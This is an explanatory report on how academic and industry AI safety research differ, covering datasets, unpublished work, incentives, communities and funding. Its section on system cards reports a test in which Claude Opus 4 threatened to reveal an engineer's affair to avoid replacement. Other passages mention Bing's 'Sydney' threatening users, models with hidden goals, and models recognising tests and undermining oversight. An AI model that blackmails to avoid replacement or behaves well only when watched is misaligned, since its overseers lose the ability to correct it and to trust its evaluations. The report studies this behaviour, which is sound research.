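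DPO also reduced the memory needed for preference training. Ordinary RLHF usually keeps four models in memory: the one being trained, its starting version, the reward model and a model that estimates future rewards. DPO needs only the first two. By the end of 2023, a doctoral student with one good processor, a downloaded model and a public preference dataset could run preference-training experiments that had recently required a company's resources.

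Universities remain at a disadvantage to companies even when they can download models. CSET notes that the most advanced models tend to be closed, and that some researchers prefer closed models because they are convenient and need no special hardware. A finding about a small Llama model may not hold for a frontier lab's best model, and researchers can't learn how people use a product from weights alone. Universities also depend on companies to keep releasing weights. When a university team studies Gemma, publication counts credit the whole paper to the university, even though Google built the model.

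### The three questions for each subject

The two sectors' research had been converging even before most of these models appeared. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (Zhao, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) compared the methods, tools, datasets and measures that language-processing papers mentioned from 2000 to 2022. Academic and industry papers became more alike, particularly after major changes in technology. Joint work is also common in safety research. Frontier labs joined many papers that they did not lead, which *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* attributes to how often lab researchers co-author and mentor other people's projects.

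Strauss and colleagues suggest that in many areas academia establishes the basic concepts and companies apply and refine them. This describes fairness and learning from preferences fairly well, but not differential privacy, mechanistic interpretability or debate. It also doesn't fit one of their own examples, the transformer, which came from Google.

The table gives an answer for each subject where the evidence allows one. Some answers rest on counts of responsible AI papers from 2010 to 2022. Universities wrote about 27 times as many of these papers as companies did, counting only papers each wrote without the other sector. To match universities' number of papers on a subject, companies would therefore have had to devote about 27 times as large a share of their papers to it. Joint papers don't affect this comparison because whole counting credits each one fully to both sectors. "No dataset"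 means that no count both isolates the subject and compares the two sectors.

| Subject | Who started it? | Who publishes most on it? | Who specialises in it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Academia, with companies joining within a few years | Academia | Probably academia for ethics and social bias; unclear for technical fairness |
| Privacy | Both together, for differential privacy | Academia, among responsible AI papers | Neither, among responsible AI papers; no dataset for AI research as a whole |
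| Robustness | Academia in computer security; both together for neural networks | No dataset | No dataset |
| Explainability | Mostly academia | Academia, among responsible AI papers | Industry, among responsible AI papers; no dataset for AI research as a whole |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Industry, building on academic work | No dataset, but mostly authors outside the three frontier labs | No dataset |
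| RLHF | Academia for the idea; OpenAI and DeepMind for the modern method | No dataset, but mostly authors outside the three frontier labs | No dataset |
| Scalable oversight | Industry, if OpenAI counts as a company before 2019 | No dataset | No dataset |

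## How much industry safety research do the datasets miss?

Publication counts miss much of companies' safety research. Companies post some results only on their own websites, put others in the documents that accompany new models, and leave others unpublished. Universities do this less, so the gaps mostly understate industry's output.

The effect on subject shares is less obvious. If a company published half of its work on every subject, its total would be too low but each subject's share would be correct. The shares go wrong when the company publishes more of its work on some subjects than on others:

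visible ratio of two subjects = true ratio × (publication rate of one subject ÷ publication rate of the other)

Suppose a company does equal amounts of work on interpretability and RLHF, and publishes 80% of its interpretability work but only 20% of its RLHF work. Anyone counting its papers would find four times as much interpretability as RLHF.

### Research on company websites

Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku is one of the best-known recent papers on mechanistic interpretability. Anthropic published it on its interpretability team's website rather than at a conference, so counts of conference papers leave it out. Strauss and colleagues found nothing from Anthropic in OpenAlex, so a search for the company there wouldn't find the study either.

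Companies also report misuse of their products on their websites. In 2025 Anthropic described people using Claude to commit recruitment fraud, develop malware, collect login details and run networks of political bots. OpenAI published a similar report that February. These reports are a form of deployment-stage research, but OpenAlex and conference proceedings would not normally include them, which makes companies look less interested in deployed systems than they are. Adding the reports may only partly correct this, because Strauss and colleagues argue that such disclosures deal almost entirely with malicious users and ignore harm from ordinary commercial use.

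The figures from Strauss and colleagues allow a rough estimate of what a search of OpenAlex alone would miss. Anthropic's 62 papers, all from outside the database, are only 4% of the five companies' generative AI papers. But if between half and three-quarters of them concerned safety, they would be 12% to 18% of the companies' safety papers. In that case, leaving out all 62 would lower the companies' safety share from 16.7% to between 14% and 15%, and the specialisation ratio from 1.4 to about 1.2.

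A dataset that missed Anthropic's papers would undercount mechanistic interpretability most, because Anthropic wrote roughly two-thirds of the papers on the subject that Delaney and colleagues found from three frontier labs. Industry work can also be miscounted as academic. If a database includes a paper by Anthropic and Stanford researchers but doesn't record the Anthropic affiliation, the paper looks purely academic.

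### A count from the labs' own lists

Counting the research that labs list on their own websites avoids relying on the databases. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 378 titles from three company websites and used a Google language model to estimate the probability that each title was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then rounded the safety probability to a yes or no and fitted a curve to each company's results over time.

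| Lab | Items | Years covered | Type of list | Trend in safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 59 | 2016–2025 | Blog posts | Rising |
| Anthropic | 86 | 2021–2025 | Blog posts | Falling |
| Google DeepMind | 233 | 2023–2025 | Index of papers | Rising slightly |

The write-up describes the trends but gives no percentages. Finke was most surprised by Anthropic's decline and concluded that its reputation as the safety company came mostly from its output around 2023.

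The three lists are too different to use for ranking the companies. A company chooses which research to feature in a blog post, while an index of papers includes much more, and OpenAI seems to be more selective about its posts than Anthropic. OpenAI's list averages about six posts a year, so one post can change a year's share by 17 percentage points. Finke reports that the companies' 90% confidence intervals overlapped or nearly overlapped.

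The decline in Anthropic's safety share may not be real. A commenter on the forum version of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* pointed out that many of the company's safety posts appear only on its alignment team's separate site, which the program had not searched. Finke agreed that a second version should include them. Suppose Anthropic's main site had 30 posts in a year, 10 of them on safety, and the alignment site had another 20 safety posts. The safety share would be 33% without the alignment site and 60% with it. If Anthropic moved more of its safety posts there over time, the main site would show a decline even if the company's overall safety share had stayed the same.

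Google DeepMind publishes a lot of research on biology and other sciences, which adds to its publication total but doesn't reflect its priorities for language models. Its safety share therefore looks low beside those of two labs that do little such work.

### System cards and internal reports

Some of the system cards that frontier labs publish with new models are substantial works of safety research. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, is about 120 pages long. It describes a test with a fictional scenario in which the model learned that the company planned to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In one version of the test, the model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs.

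OpenAlex and conference proceedings normally leave out model and system cards, and so did Strauss and colleagues. Including them would help only a little, because a 120-page card would count as one item, just like a short workshop paper. Many of the tests in a card repeat existing benchmarks, so not all of its contents are new research. Even so, excluding the cards clearly understates industry's work on safety evaluations, especially tests for dangerous abilities and deception.

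Companies also keep some work internal. Strauss and colleagues list incident reports on particular failures, test results and records of how models respond to different users. The research missed this way is mostly deployment-stage research. For example, a company could study how its users become dependent on a chatbot, change the product and publish nothing. The finding that 4% of corporate papers dealt with high-risk uses therefore covers only what companies share. They may study such uses more than that, but outside researchers can't check or build on unpublished work.

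Company rules can reduce the academic count too. According to Strauss and colleagues, universities that access company data through partnerships typically need the company's approval to publish. If the company refuses, the paper is missing from the academic count. This probably affects research on deployed products more than research on downloadable models, which universities can study without permission.

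### Do companies publish less than they used to?

Strauss and colleagues found that the number of generative AI papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They suggest that the company may have withheld research for competitive reasons, and that it was also changing from a pure research lab into the home of Google's Gemini products.

Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington also had notable declines, which makes the fall at Google DeepMind harder to interpret. It seems unlikely that three leading universities cut back on generative AI in 2024, when the main machine learning conferences accepted a third more papers than the year before. Incomplete records for recent papers could explain a decline across both sectors, as could longer author lists, which lower each institution's credit under fractional counting. Neither obviously explains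 Google DeepMind's larger drop, but the figure covers all generative AI papers, so it doesn't show whether the company's safety research fell.

Conference data also show industry's share declining. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) examined empirical papers at five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024. The percentage with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell notably. The paper describes this as a fall in the number of industry papers, but its figure shows percentages, which can fall because universities' output grew faster. Ahmed and colleagues found industry's share still rising in 2022 at ten conferences, so the date of the peak seems to depend on the conferences chosen.

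The remaining industry papers documented their methods more thoroughly than before. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* suggests they may be "essentially academic research" by company employees with academic backgrounds. If so, conference data make academic and industry research look more alike than they are, because the industry research most closely tied to products is the least likely to appear.

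*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports a similar trend in industry funding, with the percentage of papers that received it falling 14% since 2020 even as other researchers engaged with those papers more. But a university paper can have a company grant without a company author, so the decline is only indirect evidence about what companies publish.

### Tighter rules at Google DeepMind

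The clearest evidence of a deliberate change comes from current and former DeepMind scientists. In spring 2025 the Financial Times cited seven of them, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the company imposed a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive generative AI papers. Work that might expose a product's flaws or give competitors a profitable method became harder to publish.

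According to Nolan, the company replied that it still intended to publish its research and had changed its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider research community.

An embargo by itself only delays papers. If it covered a fifth of a company's papers and began in January, about a tenth of that year's papers would slip into the next year. After that, annual totals would return to normal, since each year would gain about as many delayed papers as it lost. A lasting fall in the totals would have to come from the company withholding some research permanently or doing less of it.

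The rules probably affect some safety topics more than others. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* relays claims from the same Financial Times report that the company held back results showing its own models performing worse, as well as research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Robustness research and safety evaluations often produce such results. RLHF research may also be withheld, because a better way to train a chatbot is valuable to competitors. Mechanistic interpretability research is probably safer to publish if it doesn't reveal how the company built the model.

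There are signs of similar caution elsewhere. Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, from January 2026, says that companies now keep private some research they might once have shared. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that AI companies withhold key information, but much of this information concerns the models themselves. Stanford HAI's AI Index mentions training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts. A company can withhold all of these and still publish safety research, such as a paper on debate.

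### Secrecy can make companies look more focused on safety

Companies have stronger commercial reasons to withhold capabilities research than safety research. One commenter on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* wrote that none of the three labs publishes most of its work on language model capabilities, while another said that many labs still publish commercially useful safety work. If both are right, safety makes up a larger share of the labs' published papers than of all their research.

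Unpublished company research could reverse one of the main comparisons between the sectors. In the study by Strauss and colleagues, the five companies have 255 safety papers and 1,272 others, so safety's share is 16.7%, compared with 12.2% for the universities. If the companies published all of their safety research but only two-thirds of the rest, their other research would amount to 1,908 papers. Safety's true share would then be 255 ÷ 2,163, or 11.8%, which is below the universities' share. If the companies also withheld some safety research, they would have to withhold more than a third of the rest to produce the same effect.

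Missing safety papers lower the companies' measured safety share, while missing capabilities papers raise it, and nobody outside the companies knows which effect is larger. Withheld capabilities research doesn't affect comparisons among safety topics. The main problem with those comparisons is that companies probably publish interpretability research more freely than research on RLHF or tests of their own products.

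### Security and disputes over speaking out

Some research is dangerous to publish. On 30 November 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's models on mathematical problems that could undermine encryption. According to *OpenAI Bans Crypto-Breaking Math Research, Warning a Breakthrough Could 'Melt the Internet'* (Faisal, 2026), any such work was to be limited to people who needed to know about it, and OpenAI declined to comment. The reasoning is that people who can fix a weakness should learn of it before attackers do.

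Breaking encryption isn't a safety subject, but the same reasoning applies to tests of whether a model can hack computers or help design a weapon. A detailed report on a successful test could serve as instructions. Security limits on publishing therefore keep dangerous-capability evaluations and some robustness research out of the datasets. This makes industry look less active on these subjects than it is, because companies can run such tests on models that universities can't access.

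DeepMind employees in London are also frustrated by binding restrictions on what they may say in public, according to Wilkins's *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026). Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that the disputed clauses restrict criticism for life. Google says it doesn't apply the restriction to former employees and has changed new hires' contracts, but researchers want it to change the older contracts too.

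Three researchers left OpenAI in October 2026 after the company accused them of violating its rules on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The three worked on safety and dispute the company's account, the Associated Press reports. The dispute does not show that OpenAI blocked a safety paper. But researchers who fear for their jobs may be slower to propose papers on their employer's failures, and the datasets do not capture papers that were never proposed.

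### Researchers who change employers

A count from OpenAlex could show industry publishing less when researchers have only moved between companies. OpenAlex covers Google DeepMind fairly well, but Strauss and colleagues couldn't find Anthropic's papers there. Of the research and engineering staff who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, according to data from the firm Zeki that Nolan reports. Anthropic's staff in these roles has grown by about 152% a year since 2022, compared with 27% at DeepMind. These figures cover all research and advanced engineering, not just safety.

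Researchers who move between academia and industry cause a different problem. *What holds AI safety together?* mapped co-authorship in 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025, by 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. It linked each pair of co-authors, giving less weight to links from papers with many authors. It then measured betweenness, or how often a person lies on the shortest route through the network between two others.

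Fewer than 10% of the authors had different affiliations on different papers, but they made up more than 60% of those above the 75th percentile for betweenness. Most had moved in mid-career rather than going to a company or nonprofit straight from graduate school. The group above the 75th percentile can't be a full quarter of the 1,815 authors, because 60% of a quarter would be about 272 people, and 10% of all authors is only about 182. Most authors probably scored zero, which would leave far fewer than a quarter above the cutoff.

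The method also partly produces this result. An author with only one paper in the collection is linked only to people who are linked to one another, so no shortest route between two other people passes through that author. An author with one paper also can't have changed affiliation between papers. Authors with several papers are therefore more likely both to score highly and to have more than one affiliation, even if moving between sectors does nothing to connect the field.

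Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced more papers than any other institutions, but elite universities were much more central to the collaboration network. The students who made the map conclude that the labs are surprisingly insular. Their weighting favors balanced collaborations. For example, a paper with five authors from each of two institutions creates a link with a weight of ln(1 + 25) = 3.3, while a paper with nine authors from one and one from the other creates a link with a weight of ln(1 + 9) = 2.3. A lab that adds a single university adviser to a large team therefore gains little centrality.

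Fellowships may make universities look more prominent than they are. The students acknowledge in the comments that a fellow may list a graduate programme even when the research took place in a setting close to industry. The collection is also narrow, since the students used sources such as safety forums and reading lists to hand-pick papers that represent what practitioners regard as the field's canon. It probably covers alignment and interpretability better than fairness or privacy.

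Moves between universities and companies make the comparison less reliable because a paper's affiliations show only where its authors worked at one moment. If a doctoral student does most of an interpretability project at a university, then joins Anthropic and lists only the new employer, industry gets credit for academic research. If an Anthropic researcher becomes a professor before a paper appears, academia may get credit for industry research. When more people move to companies than to universities, the errors favour industry on balance. Researchers who hold posts in both sectors at once create the same uncertainty, and which sector gets credit for their papers depends on the counting rule.

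## Why do the two sectors choose different subjects?

Some differences between the sectors would probably remain even if the datasets were complete. Researchers have offered four explanations. Companies have resources that universities lack, and they face commercial pressures. Researchers also belong to separate communities with different concerns, and funders may influence what universities study. All four explanations could be partly true, but they lead to different predictions.

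### Access to models, computing power and data

The computing power used to train leading AI models doubles about every five months, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). Companies built almost nine in ten of the notable models of 2024, and the research group Epoch AI found none from academia. In a 2024 survey, a typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics processors at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. Access is also uneven within academia. The leading American research universities used about three-quarters of the computing time on shared national systems from 2014 to 2023.

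Companies also hold most of the records of how people use their products. If access decides what people study, companies should specialise in subjects that need a frontier model, a great deal of computing or records of real use, and universities in subjects that need only mathematics, small models or public data.

Access to models and data helps explain some of industry's choices. OpenAI could test whether a weak model can supervise GPT-4 because it could train GPT-4, and it could study fairness in real ChatGPT conversations because it had the data. But mechanistic interpretability doesn't require the largest models, and universities can do it on downloadable ones, so access doesn't explain why people associate it with industry.

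Access explains the pattern in deployment-stage research less well. Companies hold the records needed for this research, yet a smaller share of their published papers covered high-risk uses than was the case for universities. Even if access limits what a sector can study, something else must influence what it chooses to study or publish.

Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked directly at the effects of computing power in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*. They reviewed 6,517 papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, and surveyed 229 first authors. Papers that used more computing power tended to get more citations. However, computing power was not strongly correlated with whether researchers worked in academia or industry, or with the kind of study they did.

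This is evidence against a simple version of the access explanation, but it covers only published research. If a university team dropped an idea because it had only four processors, that idea would not appear in the data. Processors also can't substitute for access to a closed model or its users. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) makes a related point about language-processing research, but it concerns papers' influence rather than their subjects.

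### Commercial incentives

Delaney and colleagues looked at companies' incentives partly because a count of papers would miss unpublished work. For each safety subject, they asked whether research would improve a company's reputation, help it deal with regulation or make its products more useful. The table summarises their answers for seven subjects.

| Subject | Reputation | Regulation | Usefulness |
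|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Fewer offensive replies | Fewer illegal outputs | Much more helpful chatbots |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Attracts technical staff more than customers | Could help companies obey rules on explaining decisions, or lead to stricter rules | Indirect, through a better understanding of models |
| Robustness | Fewer embarrassing failures | Helps show that high-risk systems are reliable | Allows use where mistakes are costly |
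| Safety evaluations | Support claims that a model is safe | Governments increasingly require them | May show how to make models more capable |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Could alarm the public | Could encourage regulation and lawsuits | Little |
| Multi-agent safety | Weak, because blame for failures is unclear | Hard to regulate for the same reason | Growing as companies deploy more agents |
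| Safety by design | Little public attention | Hard to require by law | Little in the near term |

Robustness research can serve both safety and commercial interests. When Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in 2023, a persona called "Sydney" emerged and threatened users, which damaged the company's reputation. A more robust system would have avoided this and been a better product.

Companies may have reasons to avoid research on model organisms, which are AI models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it. News that a company has built a deceptive model could frighten people who don't know why it did so. The research could also create legal trouble, because a court may be more likely to find a company negligent if the company knew how its products could fail.

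If incentives decide what companies study, companies should do a lot of research on RLHF and robustness and little on the last three subjects in the table. They should also prefer RLHF to debate, which may take years to become useful. The three labs' papers from 2022 to 2024 generally fit this pattern. Mechanistic interpretability fits less well, because it was the labs' second-largest subject even though the incentives to study it were fairly weak and indirect. Delaney and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's history and values may explain this.

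The analysis leaves out companies' values, although all three companies were founded partly to reduce large-scale AI risks. The reasons given are that values don't clearly favour one safety subject over another, and that companies may become more driven by profit as AI makes more money. Leaving values out makes the analysis simpler, but a company's unprofitable research can then be evidence either of its values or of a mistake in the analysis.

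Incentives can also affect the quality of research, which publication counts don't measure. A company has a reason to design safety evaluations that look rigorous but are easy to pass. Hiring outsiders to design them only partly solves this, because the company may prefer evaluators with easier tests. Delaney and colleagues therefore want governments and philanthropists to support work on evaluations regardless of how much companies do themselves.

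#### Evidence from inside companies

Interviews with company staff support the idea that responsible AI competes with commercial goals. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* reviewed 161 studies, and more than 120 of them reported that companies gave this work lower priority than other AI development. Staff described small teams, short deadlines and managers who resisted work that would cost money or delay a launch. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so the criticism also comes from within industry.

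The review also found signs that regulation influences priorities. Practitioners ranked privacy first in all four studies where they compared different concerns, probably because of laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Their rankings of fairness and transparency varied between studies. In Germany, practitioners described formal requirements for explainability that came partly from regulation and partly from clients. This may help explain why companies' responsible AI papers leaned toward explainability.

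In most of these studies, though, people described how they build products, and product teams don't necessarily choose what a company's researchers publish. Privacy also isn't clearly an industry subject in the publication data, although one might expect it to be if practitioners' priorities determined research.

#### Commercial pressure and existential risk

Strauss and colleagues add that commercial pressure and concern about existential risk both lead companies away from studying deployed systems. Research on a product's harms could hurt sales or help people sue. People concerned about existential risk, the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or a comparable disaster, tend to see the model itself as the source of danger, so they study its goals and abilities more than the products that companies build around it.

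Commercial pressure and concern about existential risk should lead companies to different subjects. Commercial pressure favours research on errors that annoy customers, and accuracy was the only sizeable area of deployment-stage research in which companies specialised more than universities. Concern about existential risk favours research on deception and power-seeking, which may not increase sales much. Only three of the frontier labs' 80 papers were about power-seeking, although much of their other research is also relevant to it.

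Concern about existential risk is a weaker explanation for the differences between the sectors because, according to Strauss and colleagues, it spread to universities too. They cite Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and Stanford HAI, though Stanford HAI is an odd example because its framework for responsible AI also covers fairness, privacy and environmental sustainability.

### Separate research communities

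Researchers may also choose subjects because of the people they learn from and work with. Roytburg and Miller trace the AI safety community to philosophical arguments about superintelligent machines, and the AI ethics community to social science and applied ethics. Some ethics researchers argue that worrying about hypothetical disasters takes money and attention from people AI already harms. Critics of ethics research reply that its calls for justice are often too vague for engineers to act on.

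To measure the divide, Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model check the papers that matched. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Each paper got a score:

paper's score = safety keywords matched ÷ all safety and ethics keywords matched

A paper that matches three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75. A score of 1 makes a paper "pure safety", 0 makes it "pure ethics", and anything in between makes it "mixed". Authors are scored the same way, based on their combined papers.

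One study mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations were within safety or within ethics.

#### Could the divide be chance?

Roytburg and Miller compared this figure with two kinds of random network. In one, they kept the collaborations but shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors. In the other, they kept the labels and each author's number of collaborators but changed who worked with whom. They ran each test 1,000 times, and fewer than 1% of the random networks were as divided as the real one.

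These tests are probably too easy to pass, because an author's label comes from the same papers that create the collaborations. Two people who write all their papers together must get the same label, even if safety and ethics researchers mix freely. Shuffling the labels or the collaborations breaks this connection, so the random networks will look less divided than the real one. A harder test would shuffle the papers' scores and then recalculate the authors' labels.

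It is also unclear how the 83.1% treats mixed authors, who make up 51% of those in the network. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' were with other ethics researchers. These figures are enough to calculate the overall share if every author belongs to one side or the other:

- Safety collaborations for each one across the divide: 0.735 ÷ 0.265 = 2.77
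- Ethics collaborations for each one across the divide: 0.682 ÷ 0.318 = 2.14
- Share within a community: (2.77 + 2.14) ÷ (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 83.1%

The exact match suggests that the calculation had no separate category for mixed authors. It can't have excluded them all, because only pure safety and pure ethics authors would remain, and a pure safety author could never have written a paper with a pure ethics author. Any keyword in a shared paper would have made one of them mixed. Roytburg and Miller therefore probably assigned many mixed authors to one side, and a different rule for assigning them could change the result.

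Other findings suggest a smaller divide. In the network, 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the communities, but also on 52.9% with shuffled labels. Most of that concentration comes from a few authors having many collaborators, not from the division between safety and ethics.

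#### From communities to sectors

Roytburg and Miller studied the divide between safety and ethics researchers but did not compare academia with industry. That divide would explain the difference between the sectors only if safety researchers were more likely to work at companies and ethics researchers at universities.

If research communities influence which subjects are studied, subjects should move when researchers do. Interpretability research moved with Chris Olah and others when they left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, also moved to Anthropic and planned to continue similar research there. But these moves were between companies, not between industry and academia, and some well-known groups don't fit a neat division between the sectors, such as Microsoft's fairness researchers and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

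Collaboration may also spread one sector's interests to the other. Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, compared papers and their code across four areas of AI. Purely academic work differed a good deal from work that had industry authors, but teams with members from both sectors chose questions and practices closer to industry's. Companies may have changed the academics' interests, but academics who already shared a company's interests would also be more likely to work with it. The study covers AI in general, not safety specifically.

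### Who pays for university research?

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) argue in *The Grey Hoodie Project* that technology companies can influence academic research by paying for it, much as tobacco companies did. A professor who needs a grant has a reason to propose work the funder will like. The funder doesn't have to intend this, and Abdalla and Abdalla don't claim that technology companies do. It is enough that the people awarding grants share a view of which problems matter and what a good solution looks like.

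One study checked the funding of computer science professors at Berkeley, MIT, Stanford and the University of Toronto against a list of 14 large technology companies. Among the 33 professors who had published on AI ethics and whose funding was known, 19 (58%) had received money directly from at least one of the companies. The count rises to 32 if it includes funding during their training and any past work for a company, even an internship.

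Financial ties were common, but these figures don't show that companies singled out ethics researchers. Among all AI professors with known funding at the same universities, 48 of 83 (also 58%) had received company money. Abdalla and Abdalla couldn't determine the funding of another 16 ethics researchers, and they warn that these four elite universities don't represent all of academia.

The paper's evidence that money changed the research is thinner. It describes a privacy workshop, organised by Google researchers, that focused more on keeping data from attackers than on privacy as a human right. It also cites leaked documents in which Google told its own scientists to "strike a positive tone". Those instructions could affect academics who worked with Google's staff, but they don't show that the company puts conditions on grants.

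#### How much research does company money support?

Company money seems less important when measured by the number of papers it funds. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* found that companies funded about 10% of papers at ten leading AI conferences from 2018 to 2022, while public and nonprofit funders supported about 51%. The rest named no funder. These figures are minimums because they come mainly from papers' acknowledgments, and they don't count safety papers separately.

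The two studies are compatible because a professor who got one Google grant in 2015 counts as industry-funded in the first, but most of that professor's papers may not count as industry-funded in the second. Neither study compares what researchers worked on before and after they received company money, which would be a better test of influence.

Company funding also doesn't easily explain the differences between the sectors. If companies push academics toward their own interests, their funding should make academic research more like industry research. It could explain why university fairness researchers often treat fairness as a mathematical problem, as Abdalla and Abdalla argue, but not why universities do so much more research on ethics and social effects. Companies also fund subjects people think of as academic. Amazon, for instance, sponsored a $20 million programme on fairness in AI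 with the US National Science Foundation.

Philanthropists could make the two sectors' research more alike by paying universities to study the same risks as frontier labs, or more different by choosing to fund subjects that companies neglect. About 5% of the safety papers at the three main machine learning conferences credit Open Philanthropy, but the acknowledgments don't show what the researchers would have studied without the money.

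### How did the 2024 forecast turn out?

Most of these explanations came after people had noticed the differences, which makes them hard to test. Delaney and colleagues also made a forecast in 2024. They didn't expect companies' incentives to increase much for studying three subjects on which the frontier labs had published few or no papers: model organisms of misalignment, multi-agent safety and safety by design.

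#### Model organisms of misalignment

This part of the forecast was the least accurate. Anthropic researchers had pioneered the subject, and Delaney and colleagues allowed that the company might continue despite its incentives, which it did. In 2025, for example, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and had several teams try to discover the goal. OpenAI also took up the subject, studying how training a model on a narrow set of bad answers can make it misbehave much more widely.

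Companies may now have more reason to study models with known flaws. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that models' ability to undermine oversight has become a major challenge for safety testing. Some models can recognise a test, so good behaviour during the test is less convincing. A company can run its tests on a model with a known flaw to see whether they detect it, which makes this research more useful for checking products than it seemed in 2024.

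#### Multi-agent safety

Delaney and colleagues expected multi-agent safety to become more relevant as companies released more AI agents, but thought that unclear responsibility for failures would continue to discourage research. They found no company papers on the subject, but this count understated companies' interest. DeepMind had a team working on games and interactions between agents, but its published tests of how well agents cooperate didn't meet the study's criteria.

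Interest has grown since then. The Singapore report, which had more than 100 contributors from companies, universities, governments and nonprofits, lists tests of several agents working together as a priority. A companion report on agents includes "multi-agent stability" among its ten principles. It also says that safety practices for multi-agent systems are less settled than some others, and that responsibility for agents is spread among developers, the businesses that use them, cloud providers and open-source projects.

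The forecast was therefore partly right. The problem of responsibility remains, but companies now have a stronger reason to work on the subject because they sell agents. The report doesn't count papers by sector, so it can't show how much of the new research comes from companies.

#### Safety by design

This part of the forecast has held up best. Nobody knows how to prove that the risk of harm from today's large neural networks is below some limit, and companies have kept improving those networks instead of replacing them.

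Much of the support for alternatives comes from outside the large companies. The British government's research agency ARIA committed £59 million to a programme on AI with mathematical safety guarantees. In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build AI without goals of its own. Casper and Mindermann's priorities include a related idea in which AI systems that don't act independently serve as safeguards for those that do.

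Outside support isn't guaranteed either. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, had long worked on the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems but moved away from that work because it doubted the research would produce results in time.

#### What the forecast can test

Three subjects are too few to show whether incentives explain what companies study. Small subjects often stay small, so someone who knew nothing about incentives could have made a similar forecast. The growth of model organisms research is the most informative result, because incentives seemed to discourage it. It suggests that a company's values matter, or that incentives can change quickly when models change.

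Delaney and colleagues also expected companies to do somewhat more research on honest AI, power-seeking, unlearning, and how to control models that may be misaligned. Their expectation about control seems to fit recent practice. According to the Singapore report, frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI inside their companies, though this doesn't show how many papers they publish about it.

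### A division of labour or a gap?

The sectors don't need to study the same things. Delaney and colleagues compare safety research to a portfolio of investments, in which outside funders should support different work from companies. If companies already spend heavily on RLHF because it improves their products, a government grant for more RLHF may add little. The money could instead support a subject with no commercial value, or independent tests that a company can't make easier for itself.

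Specialisation also doesn't have to keep knowledge within one sector. Casper and Mindermann point out that Boeing and Airbus compete but still work together on aviation safety, because an accident hurts both. They think AI companies could cooperate for the same reason by sharing some risk evaluations and standards, which reveal few commercial secrets.

Strauss and colleagues see a gap in research on harms, because the companies with the best records have the least reason to publish it and universities lack the records. Abdalla and Abdalla describe a related conflict of interest, in which academics who want to examine a company's systems critically may need that company's permission.

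Roytburg and Miller worry that if the AI safety and AI ethics communities advise government policymakers separately, the policymakers may treat bias and long-term catastrophic risks as competing problems. They argue that international reports on AI safety have largely neglected bias and fairness, while UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics don't address long-term catastrophic risks.

More research may not be enough to close the gap. According to Casper and Mindermann, existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, but developers need stronger incentives to use them. Without those incentives, a company could ignore even an excellent university paper on a harm.

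The usefulness of the division depends mainly on whether each sector can do the work the other neglects. Universities can study model organisms and safety by design with downloadable models and mathematics, so public or philanthropic money could make up for companies' lack of interest. But studying how millions of people come to depend on a chatbot requires data from the company that runs it. Universities can also run multi-agent safety experiments with downloadable models, but testing how different companies' commercial agents behave together may require competitors to cooperate, which could raise competition-law concerns.
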